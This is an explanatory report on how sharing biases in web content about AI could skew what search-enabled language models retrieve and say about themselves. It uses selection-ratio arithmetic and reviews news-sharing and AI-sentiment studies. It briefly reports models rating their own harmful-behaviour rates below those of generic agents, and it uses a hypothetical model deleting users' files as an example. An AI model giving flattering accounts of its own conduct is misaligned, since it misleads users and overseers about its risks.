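# How sharing biases in online discourse distort what AI models with web search learn about themselves

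## How a model with web search comes to read about itself

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Most models that people use as assistants can now search the web, so they can look themselves up. When a user asks a model who made it, what it costs, or whether it did what the newspapers reported, the model searches the web and writes its answer from the pages it finds. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4, which had no surname, searched the web for one and picked up a viral meme, according to a company statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced.

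People wrote those pages, and other people clicked on them, linked to them and shared them. Sharing bias is any systematic difference between what happens and what people pass on about it. Its best-known form is negativity bias, the tendency to attend to, remember or pass on bad news more than good or neutral news. If biases like these shape the web's content about AI, a model that reads about itself may end up with a skewed self-description (what it states about its own identity, abilities, history or likely conduct). Each step between the user's question and the model's answer can make the skew larger or smaller.

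### From question to answer

Engineers call the technique retrieval-augmented generation. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave it the name. They divided what a system knows between two stores. One was the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, which hold whatever the model has absorbed from its training text. The other was a copy of Wikipedia, cut into 21 million passages of about 100 words. For each question a retriever fetched a handful of passages that matched it best, the system joined each passage to the question, and the model wrote an answer. In simplified form, the chance of a given answer was a weighted sum over the passages:

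P(answer | question) ≈ Σ P(passage | question) × P(answer | question, passage)

The first factor scores how well a passage fits the question. Training shifted that score towards passages that helped produce right answers, but for a new question it still measures fit, and a passage can fit a question perfectly while describing something that rarely happens. Lewis and colleagues also showed that replacing the Wikipedia copy with a newer one updated the system's knowledge without retraining. The weights still contributed to the answers. In one set of questions, the system correctly answered 11.8% of those for which no fetched passage contained the answer.

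A retrieval-augmented model today is a language model that fetches outside documents, mostly web pages, and reads them before it answers. The fetched text joins the instructions and conversation in the model's context, which is all the text it can see as it writes. The 2020 system fetched passages for every question, but current models usually decide whether to search. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, part of the developer documentation for its Claude models, lists what prompts Claude to search: recent events, current prices, explicit requests, and information about organisations, people or products "that might have changed". A question about Claude itself fits that last description well. Claude answers from its weights when the subject is stable, such as established facts or basic science.

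Next the model writes a query, which seldom copies the user's words. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries for outside search providers, reads the results, and may then send narrower queries. Google's AI search features have a similar step, called query fan-out, in which the model generates several related queries at once. The wording could matter a great deal for questions about the model itself. A search for "Claude Opus 5 context window" returns different pages from a search for "Claude Opus 5 controversy", and when the user's question is vague, the model chooses what to search for.

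A search engine then ranks the pages. Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Web search in Latin America* that language models do not index the web themselves; they often send their queries to the same engines that people use. So the model starts from the pages those engines rank highest. Google's AI features rely on its core ranking systems, and Google says they can draw on what people write about products in blogs and forum discussions.

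The list of search results can shrink before the model reads it. Kerche and colleagues describe models that reorder the results by their own criteria, for instance by moving trusted domains up. Recent Claude models can write and run a short program that lets only the relevant parts of the results into the context, but with the basic version of Anthropic's search tool, everything the search returns goes in. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared six AI search systems with Google and Bing. The AI systems cited an average of 4.3 pages per answer, while the conventional engines returned 10.3. The average for the AI systems includes only cited pages, and a system may read others, so the number of pages that reach the context is probably higher.

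Once the pages are in its context, the model either answers or searches again. *CORE* (2026), a research system built around this loop, has the model write a sub-query, read the returned snippets, and decide after each round whether it has enough evidence. According to Anthropic, a single fact typically takes one to three searches, and a comparison takes ten or more. The user sees only the final answer, a short piece of prose with a few citations. OpenAI warns that search results and citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and advises users to open the sources. Kerche and colleagues note that people who read a finished answer are less likely to click through to its sources.

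### Where a self-description comes from

Retrieved pages compete with two other supplies of information about the model: its weights and its system prompt.

Most of what a model's weights contain comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict very large amounts of text. That text dates from before the model existed, so it describes other AI systems. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, argue that a model has no knowledge of its identity unless later training supplies it. They tested 27 models, and seven misidentified themselves. In one earlier incident they collected, Google's Bard said in Chinese that the Chinese company Baidu had developed it, and kept saying so when the user switched to English.

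The system prompt is the set of instructions and facts that the developer places in the context before the conversation starts. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) reproduces the one this model receives in Anthropic's apps. It opens with product information, including the model's name, the other Claude models on sale, and where to send billing questions. It also explains that in June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to comply with US export controls, and restored it on 1 July. Opus 5's training data ends before those events, so according to the prompt, Claude knows about them "only from this notice" and should check for newer information when it can search.

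That instruction points to the main reason models search for themselves, which is that developers release a model months after its training data ends. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives January 2026 as the end of that model's training data and 9 June 2026 as its release date. The model's weights therefore contain no reviews of the finished model, no complaints about it, and nothing about its suspension three days after launch. Its successor, Claude Fable 5.1, has a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Models overview*, so its weights may contain the first reactions to Fable 5 but none to Fable 5.1. Newer training data cannot close this gap, because people review a finished model only after its training data ends.

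A system prompt can fill part of the gap, but it is short, and the developer decides what goes into it. The model has to search for the rest or respond that it lacks the information.

### Four kinds of question

The harm a skewed set of pages can do depends on what the user asked, especially on whether anyone can check the answer.

Identity questions ask which model this is and who built it. They have definite answers that the developer knows, but models still get them wrong under pressure. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) hid identity questions inside stories, pictures and unrelated tasks, and ran 90 to 120 conversations with each of 16 models. Depending on the model, it flatly claimed to be a different one in 0% to 82% of conversations. Newer versions did much better than older ones from the same family. Between two releases, the rate fell from 61% to 11% for Moonshot's Kimi and from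 74% to 14% for Alibaba's Qwen. Krishna and Jain assume that models handle direct questions adequately, which suggests that a model rarely needs the web to identify itself. The trouble lies with questions like the one about Grok's surname, where the correct answer was that it had none but a search engine will return pages anyway.

Product facts, such as price, release date or the amount of text a model can take in, are just as easy to check, as long as the question specifies a date. A first-party source, meaning a page published by the model's developer, normally settles them. For example, Anthropic can state with authority that Fable 5 costs $10 per million input tokens (a token is a short piece of text). A first-party source does not settle every question about ability, because someone has to test the model to find out, for instance, whether it is good at contract law.

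A model's past conduct is harder to check. Suppose a user asks a model, "Did you insult someone last spring?" The developer may have logs and outsiders may have screenshots, so a single episode can be checked at least in principle, although "you" may refer to an earlier version with the same name. But users often want to know whether the model does this sort of thing regularly. Answering that also requires knowing how many conversations went fine, and reporters covering one conversation have no reason to include that number.

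Questions about likely conduct concern what the model would do, for example whether it would abandon a correct answer if the user pushed back. A model can't simply look up the answer, but researchers can put it in the situation many times and count how often it does so. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) did this for 12 models on nine behavioural tests and compared the measured rates with the models' own predictions. The correlation was +0.04, where 0 means no relation and +1 a perfect one. Showing a model the exact test questions raised it to +0.24. Asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" gave +0.28, so the models' predictions were based on a general picture of AI assistants and included little that was specific to themselves.

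In the same study, Blandfort and Pawar gave a model the record of its own measured behaviour on other items. Its predictions reached +0.19, while those of a separate model that read the same record reached +0.28. A good record is evidently more useful than introspection, but web coverage is very different from a table of measured rates. Blandfort and Pawar also found that where a high rate would be harmful, models put their own rate about 15 percentage points below the rate they gave for a generic AI agent. On such questions, then, what a model learned in training favours a flattering self-estimate, and negative pages would push the estimate the other way. The two errors may partly offset each other, but the experiments did not test this.

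### Three faults in what the model reads

A page can mislead a model about itself in three ways, and they call for different cures.

A false report describes something that did not happen, or attributes a real event to the wrong model. Someone who checks the claim can find the error, and a search system that avoids unreliable sites would leave out some false reports.

A true report can also be over-represented. A model might delete a user's files once in ten thousand sessions, while four of the five pages it retrieves describe such deletions. Every page may be accurate, but an answer based on them would make a rare accident look common. Only information about how often the deletions happen can correct this. Sharing bias produces this error most directly, and a search system that rewards only accuracy will not remove it.

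Finally, a true report can go out of date. An article from 13 June 2026 saying that the public could not use Claude Fable 5 was correct that day and wrong from 1 July. The search results Claude receives include a field for when the site was last updated, but this helps only somewhat, because a site can change long after a particular sentence was written. Sharing bias can make this problem worse too. If more people share the news of a suspension than the news that it has ended, the outdated report will be easier to find than the correction.

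Product facts are most vulnerable to outdated reports, and identity is most vulnerable to false ones. For how a model has behaved or is likely to behave, the main worry is over-representation, the only one of these three problems whose size we can work out with simple arithmetic.

### The arithmetic of selection

Several steps separate an event from a model's context, and most items drop out at each one. Nobody writes about most conversations with an AI system, few people share most of what does get written, and most pages never rank near the top of a search. A step's selection ratio is how many times as likely a negative item is to pass it as a non-negative item. A ratio above 1 raises the share of negative items, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

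The rule for combining steps uses odds, that is, the number of negative items divided by the number of others:

odds after selection = odds before × ratio of step 1 × ratio of step 2 × …

The table works through an example with invented numbers. It starts with a million episodes, 10% of them failures, and applies ratios of 3, 2 and 1.5.

| Stage | Ratio | Failures left | Others left | Share of failures |
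|---|---|---|---|---|
| All episodes | | 100,000 | 900,000 | 10% |
| Someone writes it up (3% of failures, 1% of others) | 3 | 3,000 | 9,000 | 25% |
| People share it (20% and 10%) | 2 | 600 | 900 | 40% |
| A search engine ranks it highly (15% and 10%) | 1.5 | 90 | 90 | 50% |

The odds begin at 1 to 9. The three ratios, none of them large, multiply to 9, which brings the odds to 1 to 1, so half the surviving pages describe failures. The absolute rates don't affect this share. If people had written up 30% of failures and 10% of other episodes, there would be ten times as many pages at every later stage, but the shares would be the same. The ratios have to multiply odds, not percentages, since nine times 10% would give 90%, which is far too high. The result also depends on the starting failure rate. With the same three ratios, a failure rate of 1% becomes a page share of about 8%, so a rare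 failure stays in the minority even though the pages exaggerate it eightfold.

Suppose that the model reads five results, close to the average that Zhang and colleagues found in citations, and that each is an independent draw from the surviving pages. The chance that none of them describes a failure is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, so the model sees at least one failure 97% of the time. If the pages were a fair sample of the episodes, it would still see at least one 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵), so one negative page among five is no evidence of bias. The expected number of negative pages is a better guide to the skew, since it rises from 0.5 in the fair case to 2.5 in the skewed one. A model that reads ten pages will see at least one failure 99.9% of the time in the skewed case and 65% of the time in the fair one.

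One complication is that ratios measured in separate studies may overlap. Each ratio has to be measured on only the items that passed the earlier steps. If a search engine ranks pages highly partly because many people have linked to them, a ranking ratio measured across all pages already includes some of the effect of sharing, and multiplying it by the sharing ratio counts that effect twice.

A later step can also undo the earlier ones. If the table had a fourth step, in which the search system favored documentation and reference pages over stories about incidents with a selection ratio of 1/9, the odds would return to 1 to 9 and the share of failures to 10%, where it began. A ratio of 1/3 would leave the share at 25%. A ratio of 1/20 would lower it to about 5%, and the model would then read an account of itself that is more favorable than the truth. Proving that people share bad news about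 AI more than good news would therefore not prove that models read too much bad news. The model's query, the engine's ranking and the final filtering all come in between, and any of them could have a ratio above or below 1.

The third complication is copying. When one outlet publishes a striking story, others rewrite it, so five search results may all descend from a single event and no longer be independent. Suppose each story has a 50% chance of being about a failure. With five independent pages, the model has a 97% chance of reading about at least one failure and a 3% chance of reading about nothing but failures. If all five pages retell one story, both chances are 50%. If they go back to two separate stories, the chance of reading about at least one failure is 75%. Copying thus makes what the model reads swing between extremes, depending on which story happened to spread, and a model that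 treated the five pages as independent evidence would be badly overconfident.

Copies can shift the average too. If a failure typically leads to four pages and any other episode to two, copying alone doubles the odds that a page describes a failure, and the calculation should include this factor with the others. Some search systems remove repeats. *CORE* replaces a snippet that reappears in a later search with a short reference to the earlier one. But a journalist's rewrite of the same story uses different words, so it would presumably still appear as new evidence.

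## Experiments and records of what people click on and share

The ratios in the example above were invented, but researchers have measured real ones for ordinary news by comparing how often people click on, share or retell negative items and other items. The results range from a strong preference for bad news to a mild preference against it. They differ partly because researchers mean different things by "negative" and partly because some count clicks while others count shares or retellings.

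### Clicks on headlines

Upworthy was an American website that became famous between 2013 and 2015 for headlines designed to attract clicks. Its editors wrote several headlines for a story, and the site showed each visitor one of them at random and counted the clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 22,743 of these randomised trials, which covered about 105,000 variations and 5.7 million clicks. Many trials varied only the picture beside the headline. Excluding those left 12,448 trials, with just over four headlines in each.

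The researchers used a standard word list to count the positive and negative words in each headline. The most common negative words were "wrong", "bad" and "awful". In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each extra negative word raised the click-through rate (the share of viewers who clicked) by 2.3%, a selection ratio of 1.023 per word, and each extra positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes, so one more negative word would raise the average click-through rate from 1.39% to about 1.42%, or three more clicks for every 10,000 times the site showed the headline. Upworthy presented itself as a source of positive news, so its readers had not come looking for negative stories.

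Each visitor saw a randomly chosen headline, so the words must have caused the difference in clicks. But all the headlines in a trial led to the same article, so the trials show that a story attracts more readers when its headline has a word like "awful" in it, not whether people would rather read about a disaster than a success. That question matters more for a model reading about itself, because over-representation depends on which events people hear about at all.

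Robertson and colleagues also scored the headlines for four emotions. When the proportion of sad words rose by one standard deviation, the odds of a click rose by 0.7%. The same increase in joyful words lowered the odds by 0.9%, and in fearful words by 0.7%. The result for angry words was inconclusive. The team had predicted that fear and anger would both attract clicks, but even in this one dataset the effect of negative words depended on which emotion they expressed.

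Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023), in *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, used the same archive to study which of two headlines for a story would get more clicks. Across 24,333 pairs, negative-emotion words helped, with a log-odds coefficient of 0.18. This means that a headline with a negative-emotion word would beat an otherwise equal rival without one about 54.5% of the time. Words such as "I" and "my" helped more (0.24), while positive-emotion words had no clear effect. Using all the language features the team had chosen, their model picked the winner in 54.4% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

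That is a weak effect on clicks, but a publisher can turn it into a larger difference in which headlines stay on the page. If an editor runs whichever headline won the test and discards the other, the negative version stays up 54.5% of the time and the alternative 45.5%, a selection ratio of 1.2.

Both teams registered their hypotheses before they received most of the data, which protects against picking results afterwards. Their studies are not independent replications, though, since they used the same clicks and the same word list. Matias (2024), one of the archive's keepers, reported that 22% of its tests, all run between June 2013 and January 2014, had probably not assigned visitors at random. The likely cause was a cache that served everyone the same headline for a while before moving on to the next. Both teams repeated their analyses without the suspect tests and got nearly identical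 results.

### Links and posts on social media

Watson, van der Linden and colleagues (2024) studied sharing rather than clicking in *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media*. They counted about 579 million Facebook and Twitter (now X) posts linking to 95,282 articles that the *Daily Mail*, the *Guardian*, the *New York Times* and the *New York Post* published between 2019 and the end of 2021. They used a word list to classify the articles by tone and adjusted for other characteristics of each article. Negative articles received 91% more posts.

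Negative articles received 98% more posts on Facebook and 34% more on Twitter. For individual outlets, the increase ranged from 30% to 150% on Facebook, while on Twitter it was between 26% and 36% for all four outlets. The effect was larger for right-leaning papers than for left-leaning ones on Facebook (122% against 70%) but not on Twitter. Watson and colleagues wonder whether Facebook's algorithms promote negative material more strongly. They also note that they collected the two platforms' counts by different methods, which may explain some of the gap.

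Negative articles about politics, world news, local news and family life attracted more posts almost everywhere, but the results for sport were mixed. In political coverage, the advantage was largest when the article was about the other side's politicians. Resharing added to the initial advantage. Counting retweets along with the original tweets raised the Twitter figure from 34% to 61%.

Unlike the Upworthy trials, this comparison involves different articles about different events, which is closer to what the selection ratio is supposed to measure. But it supports a weaker causal claim, because a negative article may report something bigger or more urgent than a positive one, and no set of controls can fully rule that out.

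The main evidence on the other side comes from Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak (2025), in *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement*. They trained a classifier to label 6.08 million Facebook posts from 97 news organisations in six countries, published between January 2020 and April 2024. By their estimate, only 12.6% of the posts were negative. Those posts received about 15% fewer reactions (likes and similar responses) and 13% fewer comments than the rest. Shares did not differ significantly overall, although some estimates for negative posts in the United States and Poland were significantly lower.

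Several differences between the two studies could explain why negative articles attracted nearly twice as many Facebook posts in one and no extra shares in the other. Watson and colleagues counted people who posted an article to Facebook themselves, whereas Talaga and colleagues counted shares of posts the news organisation had already put there, after its staff had chosen which stories to promote. The studies also covered different outlets and labelled articles differently, one with a word list and the other with a trained classifier, and these methods will disagree about many articles. Neither team applied the other's measure to its own material, so it is hard to say which difference matters most.

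Another possible reason is statistical. Watson and colleagues modelled the logarithm of the number of posts, so their 1.91 describes a typical article. The pattern can be different for totals, because a few very popular items account for much of the sharing. In Talaga's data, the median post received 5 shares and the mean was 104.5. If the most popular stories are less negative than the rest, a typical negative article could be shared more than other typical articles, while bad news still makes up an ordinary proportion of all shares.

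Talaga's results also show why likes are a poor measure of sharing. Negative posts received fewer reactions but about as many shares as other posts. Rathje and Van Bavel (2025), in *The Psychology of Virality*, a review of research on why information spreads, describe a similar "paradox of virality," in which widely shared content is often not widely liked.

### Valence, arousal, novelty and moral emotion

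"Bad news" combines several properties that psychologists distinguish. Valence is whether an item is positive or negative. Arousal is how strongly it stirs up the reader. Anger and anxiety are negative with high arousal, sadness is negative with low arousal, and awe is positive with high arousal. Novelty is how far an item departs from what the reader already knows. Moral emotion is feeling tied to right and wrong, such as outrage or compassion. A story about a chatbot that insulted a grieving customer might be negative, arousing, novel and morally charged, while a story about a chatbot that was slow one day is negative but has little of the other three properties.

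The best-known evidence for separating arousal from valence comes from e-mail. In *What Makes Online Content Viral?*, Berger and Milkman (2011) tracked all 6,956 articles that appeared on the *New York Times* home page between 30 August and 30 November 2008. Every 15 minutes, a program recorded which articles were on the newspaper's most e-mailed list, and a fifth of the articles made the list. They measured each article's positivity by counting its positive and negative words. For 2,566 articles, raters who did not know the hypotheses also judged how much anger, anxiety, awe and sadness each one evoked.

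Positive articles were more likely to make the list than negative ones, even after adjusting for how prominently the newspaper had displayed them. Arousal had a separate effect. Articles that evoked awe, anger or anxiety were more likely to make the list, and sad ones were less likely. Berger and Milkman then varied the emotion directly in laboratory experiments, and the results supported arousal as the mechanism. They attribute the advantage of positive articles to self-presentation, since most people would rather be known for sharing cheerful things. The audience is probably part of the reason too. Of 343 readers Berger and Milkman surveyed, 82% said they had last shared an article with a friend or relative, and people may not send their relatives the same things they post to strangers.

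On Upworthy, sad words attracted clicks and fearful words put people off, whereas sad articles were less likely to make the e-mail list and articles that evoked anxiety spread further. Robertson and colleagues suggest that such reversals occur because a click is private and shows what someone wants to read, while a share is public and also reflects how the person wants to look. If they are right, a sad story could gain clicks but lose shares, and its overall selection ratio could be above or below 1.

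Two recent studies of teenagers are consistent with these findings, though both measured only stated intentions. In *Emotional responses and engagement with misinformation in adolescents* (2026), those who reacted to an item with fear rated their willingness to share it 0.87 points higher than those who felt nothing in particular. The difference was 0.77 points for anger and 0.45 for sadness. In *Good news or bad news?* (2025), 53 high-school students rated their willingness to share positive headlines at 3.66 on a six-point scale, and negative ones at 3.00. The second study is too small to be strong evidence alone, but its result agrees with Berger and Milkman's.

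In *The spread of true and false news online*, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) traced about 126,000 stories, each verified as true or false, that some 3 million people tweeted between 2006 and 2017. After adjusting for many other factors, they found that false stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones. The effect was strongest for political stories. Automated accounts spread true and false stories at the same rate, so human choices were the likely cause of the difference. People also perceived the false stories as more novel, and the researchers suggest that this is part of why they shared them.

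The figure of 1.7 is a real selection ratio, but it compares false stories with true ones, so it isn't direct evidence about negative reports. It also covers only stories that somebody had thought worth checking. If surprise drives sharing, as the part about novelty suggests, the ratio for failures should grow as failures become rarer, because rare events are more surprising than common ones. None of these studies tested this. A calculation that uses the same ratio for a 10% failure rate and a 1% rate would then understate the exaggeration at 1%.

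Researchers have debated the effect of moral-emotional language the longest. *Emotion Shapes the Diffusion of Moralized Content in Social Networks* (Brady, Wills and colleagues, 2017) examined about 563,000 messages on gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Messages got about 20% more retweets for each additional moral-emotional word. The word list included "compassion" as well as "kill" and "protest", so it does not measure negativity.

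Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, reproduced that result on the original data and then tried the method on six other collections of tweets. They found the effect in two of them, and in one of those it vanished after they adjusted for factors such as the author's number of followers. They also counted the letters X, Y and Z in each message, which have no plausible influence on whether people share it. That count predicted wider spread in four of the six collections, and in five it predicted spread better than the number of moral-emotional words did. Large collections of tweets contain so many incidental correlations that a significant coefficient is very weak evidence that a feature of a message makes people share it.

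Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025) replied with much more data in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*. In a pre-registered replication on 849,266 messages, each moral-emotional word was associated with 15% more sharing. A meta-analysis of 27 studies from five laboratories, covering 4.8 million messages, found a 12% increase, with a confidence interval from 6% to 19%. These results largely settle whether the correlation is consistent, but adding more observational studies doesn't resolve Burton's objection about what causes it. Experiments are better suited to testing the cause, and Brady and Van Bavel (2025) found in theirs that moral-emotional wording raised people's intention to share a message.

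Later in 2025, *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data* (Cheng, Rice and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the three original collections and Burton's six, using a language model instead of a word list. It found a significant effect of moral content in seven of the nine. For gun control, the ratio was 0.98 with a word list and 3.73 with the language model. Better measurement can hardly explain a jump of that size, since the model agreed with human judges on whether a tweet was moral 72% of the time, compared with 68% to 70% for the word lists. More probably, the first ratio is the effect of each extra word and the second is the effect of the whole message being moral. The analysis is still work in progress, and 12% per word remains the safer estimate.

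On Upworthy, however, headlines with more moral words received fewer clicks. One standard deviation more moral language cut the odds of a click by about 2.4%, a larger effect than that of negative words. Moral language seems to make people more likely to share a message they have already read and want to be seen endorsing, but less likely to click on a headline.

### Retelling a story and agreeing to share it

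Much of the web consists of people retelling, in their own words, reports they have read. In *From Storytelling to Facebook*, Acerbi (2022) used the same short stories to compare retelling with sharing. Each story had two versions that differed in one detail. For example, a hospital outbreak spread through contaminated faeces in one version and through ordinary touch in the other. One pair of stories tested disgust, another threat, and a third negative content in general.

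In the first experiment, 1,080 British participants formed chains of three. The first person read the story and rewrote it as if telling a friend, the second rewrote that version, and the third rewrote the second's. Acerbi counted how many of the original nine to eleven facts remained at each stage. In the second experiment, 1,200 other people read the stories and said whether they would share them. Half imagined posting anonymously on a large site such as Reddit, and the other half to their friends.

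Negative content had an advantage in both tasks. Threatening content survived retelling better than its neutral counterpart, but people were no more willing to share it. Disgusting content had no advantage in either task, and in the anonymous condition people were actually less willing to share it. Acerbi suggests that biases may be stronger in retelling, because a person has to remember and reproduce the story, while sharing takes one press of a button. With one pair of stories for each kind of content, that remains a suggestion. (Whether language models show a similar bias when they retell a story is a separate question, which later experiments address.)

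The sharing results can be converted into a selection ratio. The odds of agreeing to share the negative version were about 1.9 times those for the neutral version when people imagined posting anonymously, and 1.8 times when they imagined posting to friends. These odds ratios overstate the ratio of probabilities because sharing was fairly common. Participants agreed to share about 27% of the stories in the anonymous condition and 18% in the friends condition. If the sharing rate for the negative story was near those averages, the selection ratio was between 1.6 and 1.7 in both conditions. The retelling results can't be converted this way because that task measured how much of a story survived and didn't let participants choose whether to pass it on.

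### How large the effects are

None of these studies tracked how the items people clicked on or shared ranked in search results. A click can influence which headline a publisher keeps. A share shows a link to the sharer's contacts on a social platform, but a search engine that ranks pages by the links between websites may give that share little or no weight. To affect a search ranking, a preference for bad news has to influence what other sites publish or link to. Watson and colleagues think journalists may write more negative stories once they see how widely those stories are shared, but they did not test this. None of the studies analyzed news about AI separately.

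The table gives the ratios that can be calculated from each study's design. Only comparisons between negative and other items are selection ratios in the sense used so far. The figures for false news and moral-emotional words measure something else, so using them as multipliers in a calculation about negativity would be a mistake.

| Study | What people did | Comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
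| Robertson and colleagues | Clicked on a headline | One more negative word | 1.02 |
| Gligorić and colleagues | Preferred one of two headlines | Negative-emotion word in only one | 1.2, if the publisher keeps the winner |
| Watson and colleagues | Posted a link on Facebook | Negative articles and others | 1.98 |
| Watson and colleagues | Posted a link on Twitter | Negative articles and others | 1.34 |
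| Talaga and colleagues | Reacted to a Facebook post | Negative posts and others | 0.85 |
| Talaga and colleagues | Shared a Facebook post | Negative posts and others | No significant difference from 1 |
| Berger and Milkman | E-mailed an article | Negative and positive articles | Below 1 |
| Acerbi | Agreed to share a story | Negative and neutral versions | 1.6 to 1.7 |
| Vosoughi and colleagues | Retweeted a story | False and true stories | 1.7 |
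| Brady and colleagues (2025) | Shared a message | One more moral-emotional word | 1.12 |

The click and share ratios for negative items should not be multiplied together either. Watson and colleagues started from published articles, regardless of how many people had clicked on them, so their figure already includes any advantage negative articles had in attracting readers.

Estimates of the sharing ratio for negative news range from somewhat below 1 to about 2, with roughly 2.5 for the most extreme outlet on Facebook. If a tenth of all articles were negative, a ratio of 2 would raise their share of the links people post to about 18%, and a ratio of 2.5 would raise it to about 22%. The ratios in the earlier example multiplied to 9, which produced an even split. With a sharing ratio of 2, the other steps would have to multiply to 4.5 to produce the same split.

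## What is written and shared about AI systems

Studies of what people write about AI mostly measure how many articles or posts are positive, negative or neutral. The results vary a great deal by source. News coverage ranges from mildly favourable to about a third negative, and recent samples of users' posts tend to be more negative. Researchers know much less about which of these articles and posts people share.

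### News about AI

Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used two language models to label the tone of 8,924 articles about AI that 12 English-language outlets published between January 2022 and September 2024. In North America, 33.1% of the articles were negative, compared with 12.8% to 14.7% in China, India and the Middle East. Piper and Pearman also labelled 4,000 articles from the same outlets that mentioned "AI" or "artificial intelligence" but were mainly about something else. Of the North American ones, 40.8% were negative. The odds that a North American article was negative were about 0.7 times as high for articles about AI as for these other articles. Articles about AI were also less often negative in the other regions.

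These outlets' AI coverage is gloomy because their coverage in general is gloomy. However, North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary lesson, for example about risk or regulation, and a gap of 5.0 points remained after adjusting for tone.

Other samples are more positive. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* examined 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025 and found 18.3% positive and 5.1% negative. For Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026), researchers coded 498 articles by hand and rated 47% positive and 32% neutral, which leaves at most 21% negative. Both results are compatible with Piper and Pearman's. A headline gives a classifier few words to work with, so most are rated neutral, and the Danish articles were about companies using AI, a subject on which the companies supply much of the news.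 *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) found a cautious tone overall in three American dailies, but a more positive one where only developers or vendors discussed their own tools.

### Posts by users

*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) is the study that comes closest to showing what a model would find by searching for its own name. The researchers collected 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit communities, from October 2022 to December 2025, and used a language model to identify which AI systems each post mentioned. They also classified the tone of posts that named only one system. Of these posts, 38% were negative towards the system, 20% were positive and 42% were neutral.

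The average combines opposite trends for OpenAI and Anthropic. The negative share of posts about OpenAI's models rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025. The negative share for Anthropic's models fell from 49% in late 2023 to 27% in late 2025, while the positive share rose from about 20% to 35%. A Claude model that read a fair sample of late-2025 Reddit posts about Anthropic's models would find more praise than complaints, while a GPT model that read about OpenAI's models would find more complaints than praise.

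Many of the complaints were about the service around a model. After DeepSeek released R1, the number of posts about it jumped from 119 to 2,253 between periods of equal length, and the share that were negative rose by 16 percentage points, largely because new users kept running into errors and downtime. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew the older GPT-4o, which many users were attached to. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that 27.2% of that week's posts in the main ChatGPT community complained about the new version, the loss of the old one, or missing conversations. Such posts go out of date once the company fixes the fault.

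Tone also depends on the platform and when people are posting. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that 30.6% of sampled tweets from the first months after ChatGPT's launch were positive and 51.0% were neutral. *Exploring Public Perceptions of Generative AI in Libraries* (2025) found that 45.2% of posts on X were negative, but about 41% of all the posts it collected came from September 2024 alone. *AI as We Describe It* (2025) found that discussions of language models in health were most optimistic on TikTok and YouTube and neutral on average in the news.

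The most negative sample comes from education. *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (Yüce, Dai and colleagues, 2026) analysed 253,222 posts and comments about AI from 26 Reddit communities for teachers and students, and classified 64.2% as negative and 29.0% as positive. The classifier scored the mood of the text, not the writer's opinion of AI, so a student's protest against a false accusation of cheating counts as negative even if it doesn't criticise ChatGPT.

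| Study | Material | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piper and Pearman | North American news articles, 2022–24 | 33.1% | Not stated |
| *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* | News headlines, 2024–25 | 5.1% | 18.3% |
| Constructive Institute | Danish articles on AI in companies, 2025 | At most 21% | 47% |
| *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* | Early tweets about ChatGPT | At most 18% | 30.6% |
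| Rahimzadeh and colleagues | Reddit posts naming one AI system, 2022–25 | 38% | 20% |
| *Exploring Public Perceptions of Generative AI in Libraries* | X posts about AI and libraries | 45.2% | 19.1% |
| Yüce and colleagues | Reddit posts and comments on AI in education, 2022–26 | 64.2% | 29.0% |

Calculating a selection ratio from these percentages also requires knowing what share of people's experiences with a chatbot are bad, which nobody has measured. If the share were 20%, Reddit's 38% would imply a ratio of about 2.5 for the step from having an experience to posting about it. If it were 5%, the ratio would be about 12.

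### What people amplify

No study appears to have measured how the sharing of posts about named AI models varies with the posts' tone. The closest evidence is about comments. Yüce and colleagues sorted their material into 17 themes and found that the more negative a theme was, the more comments its posts drew, with a rank correlation of −0.72. Teachers' short, emotional reactions to AI drew 37.5 comments per post, while comparisons of AI tools drew 4.7. There were exceptions, such as posts about AI replacing whole professions, which were negative but drew only 8.0 comments each, perhaps because nobody had a personal dispute to settle.

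That correlation compares themes, so it can't show whether a harsh post draws more comments than a mild one on the same subject. Comment counts also reflect how much people argue about a post more than how widely it spreads, and Talaga and colleagues found that negative news posts on Facebook drew fewer comments. The best available guess for AI is still the range given earlier for news in general, from somewhat below 1 to about 2.

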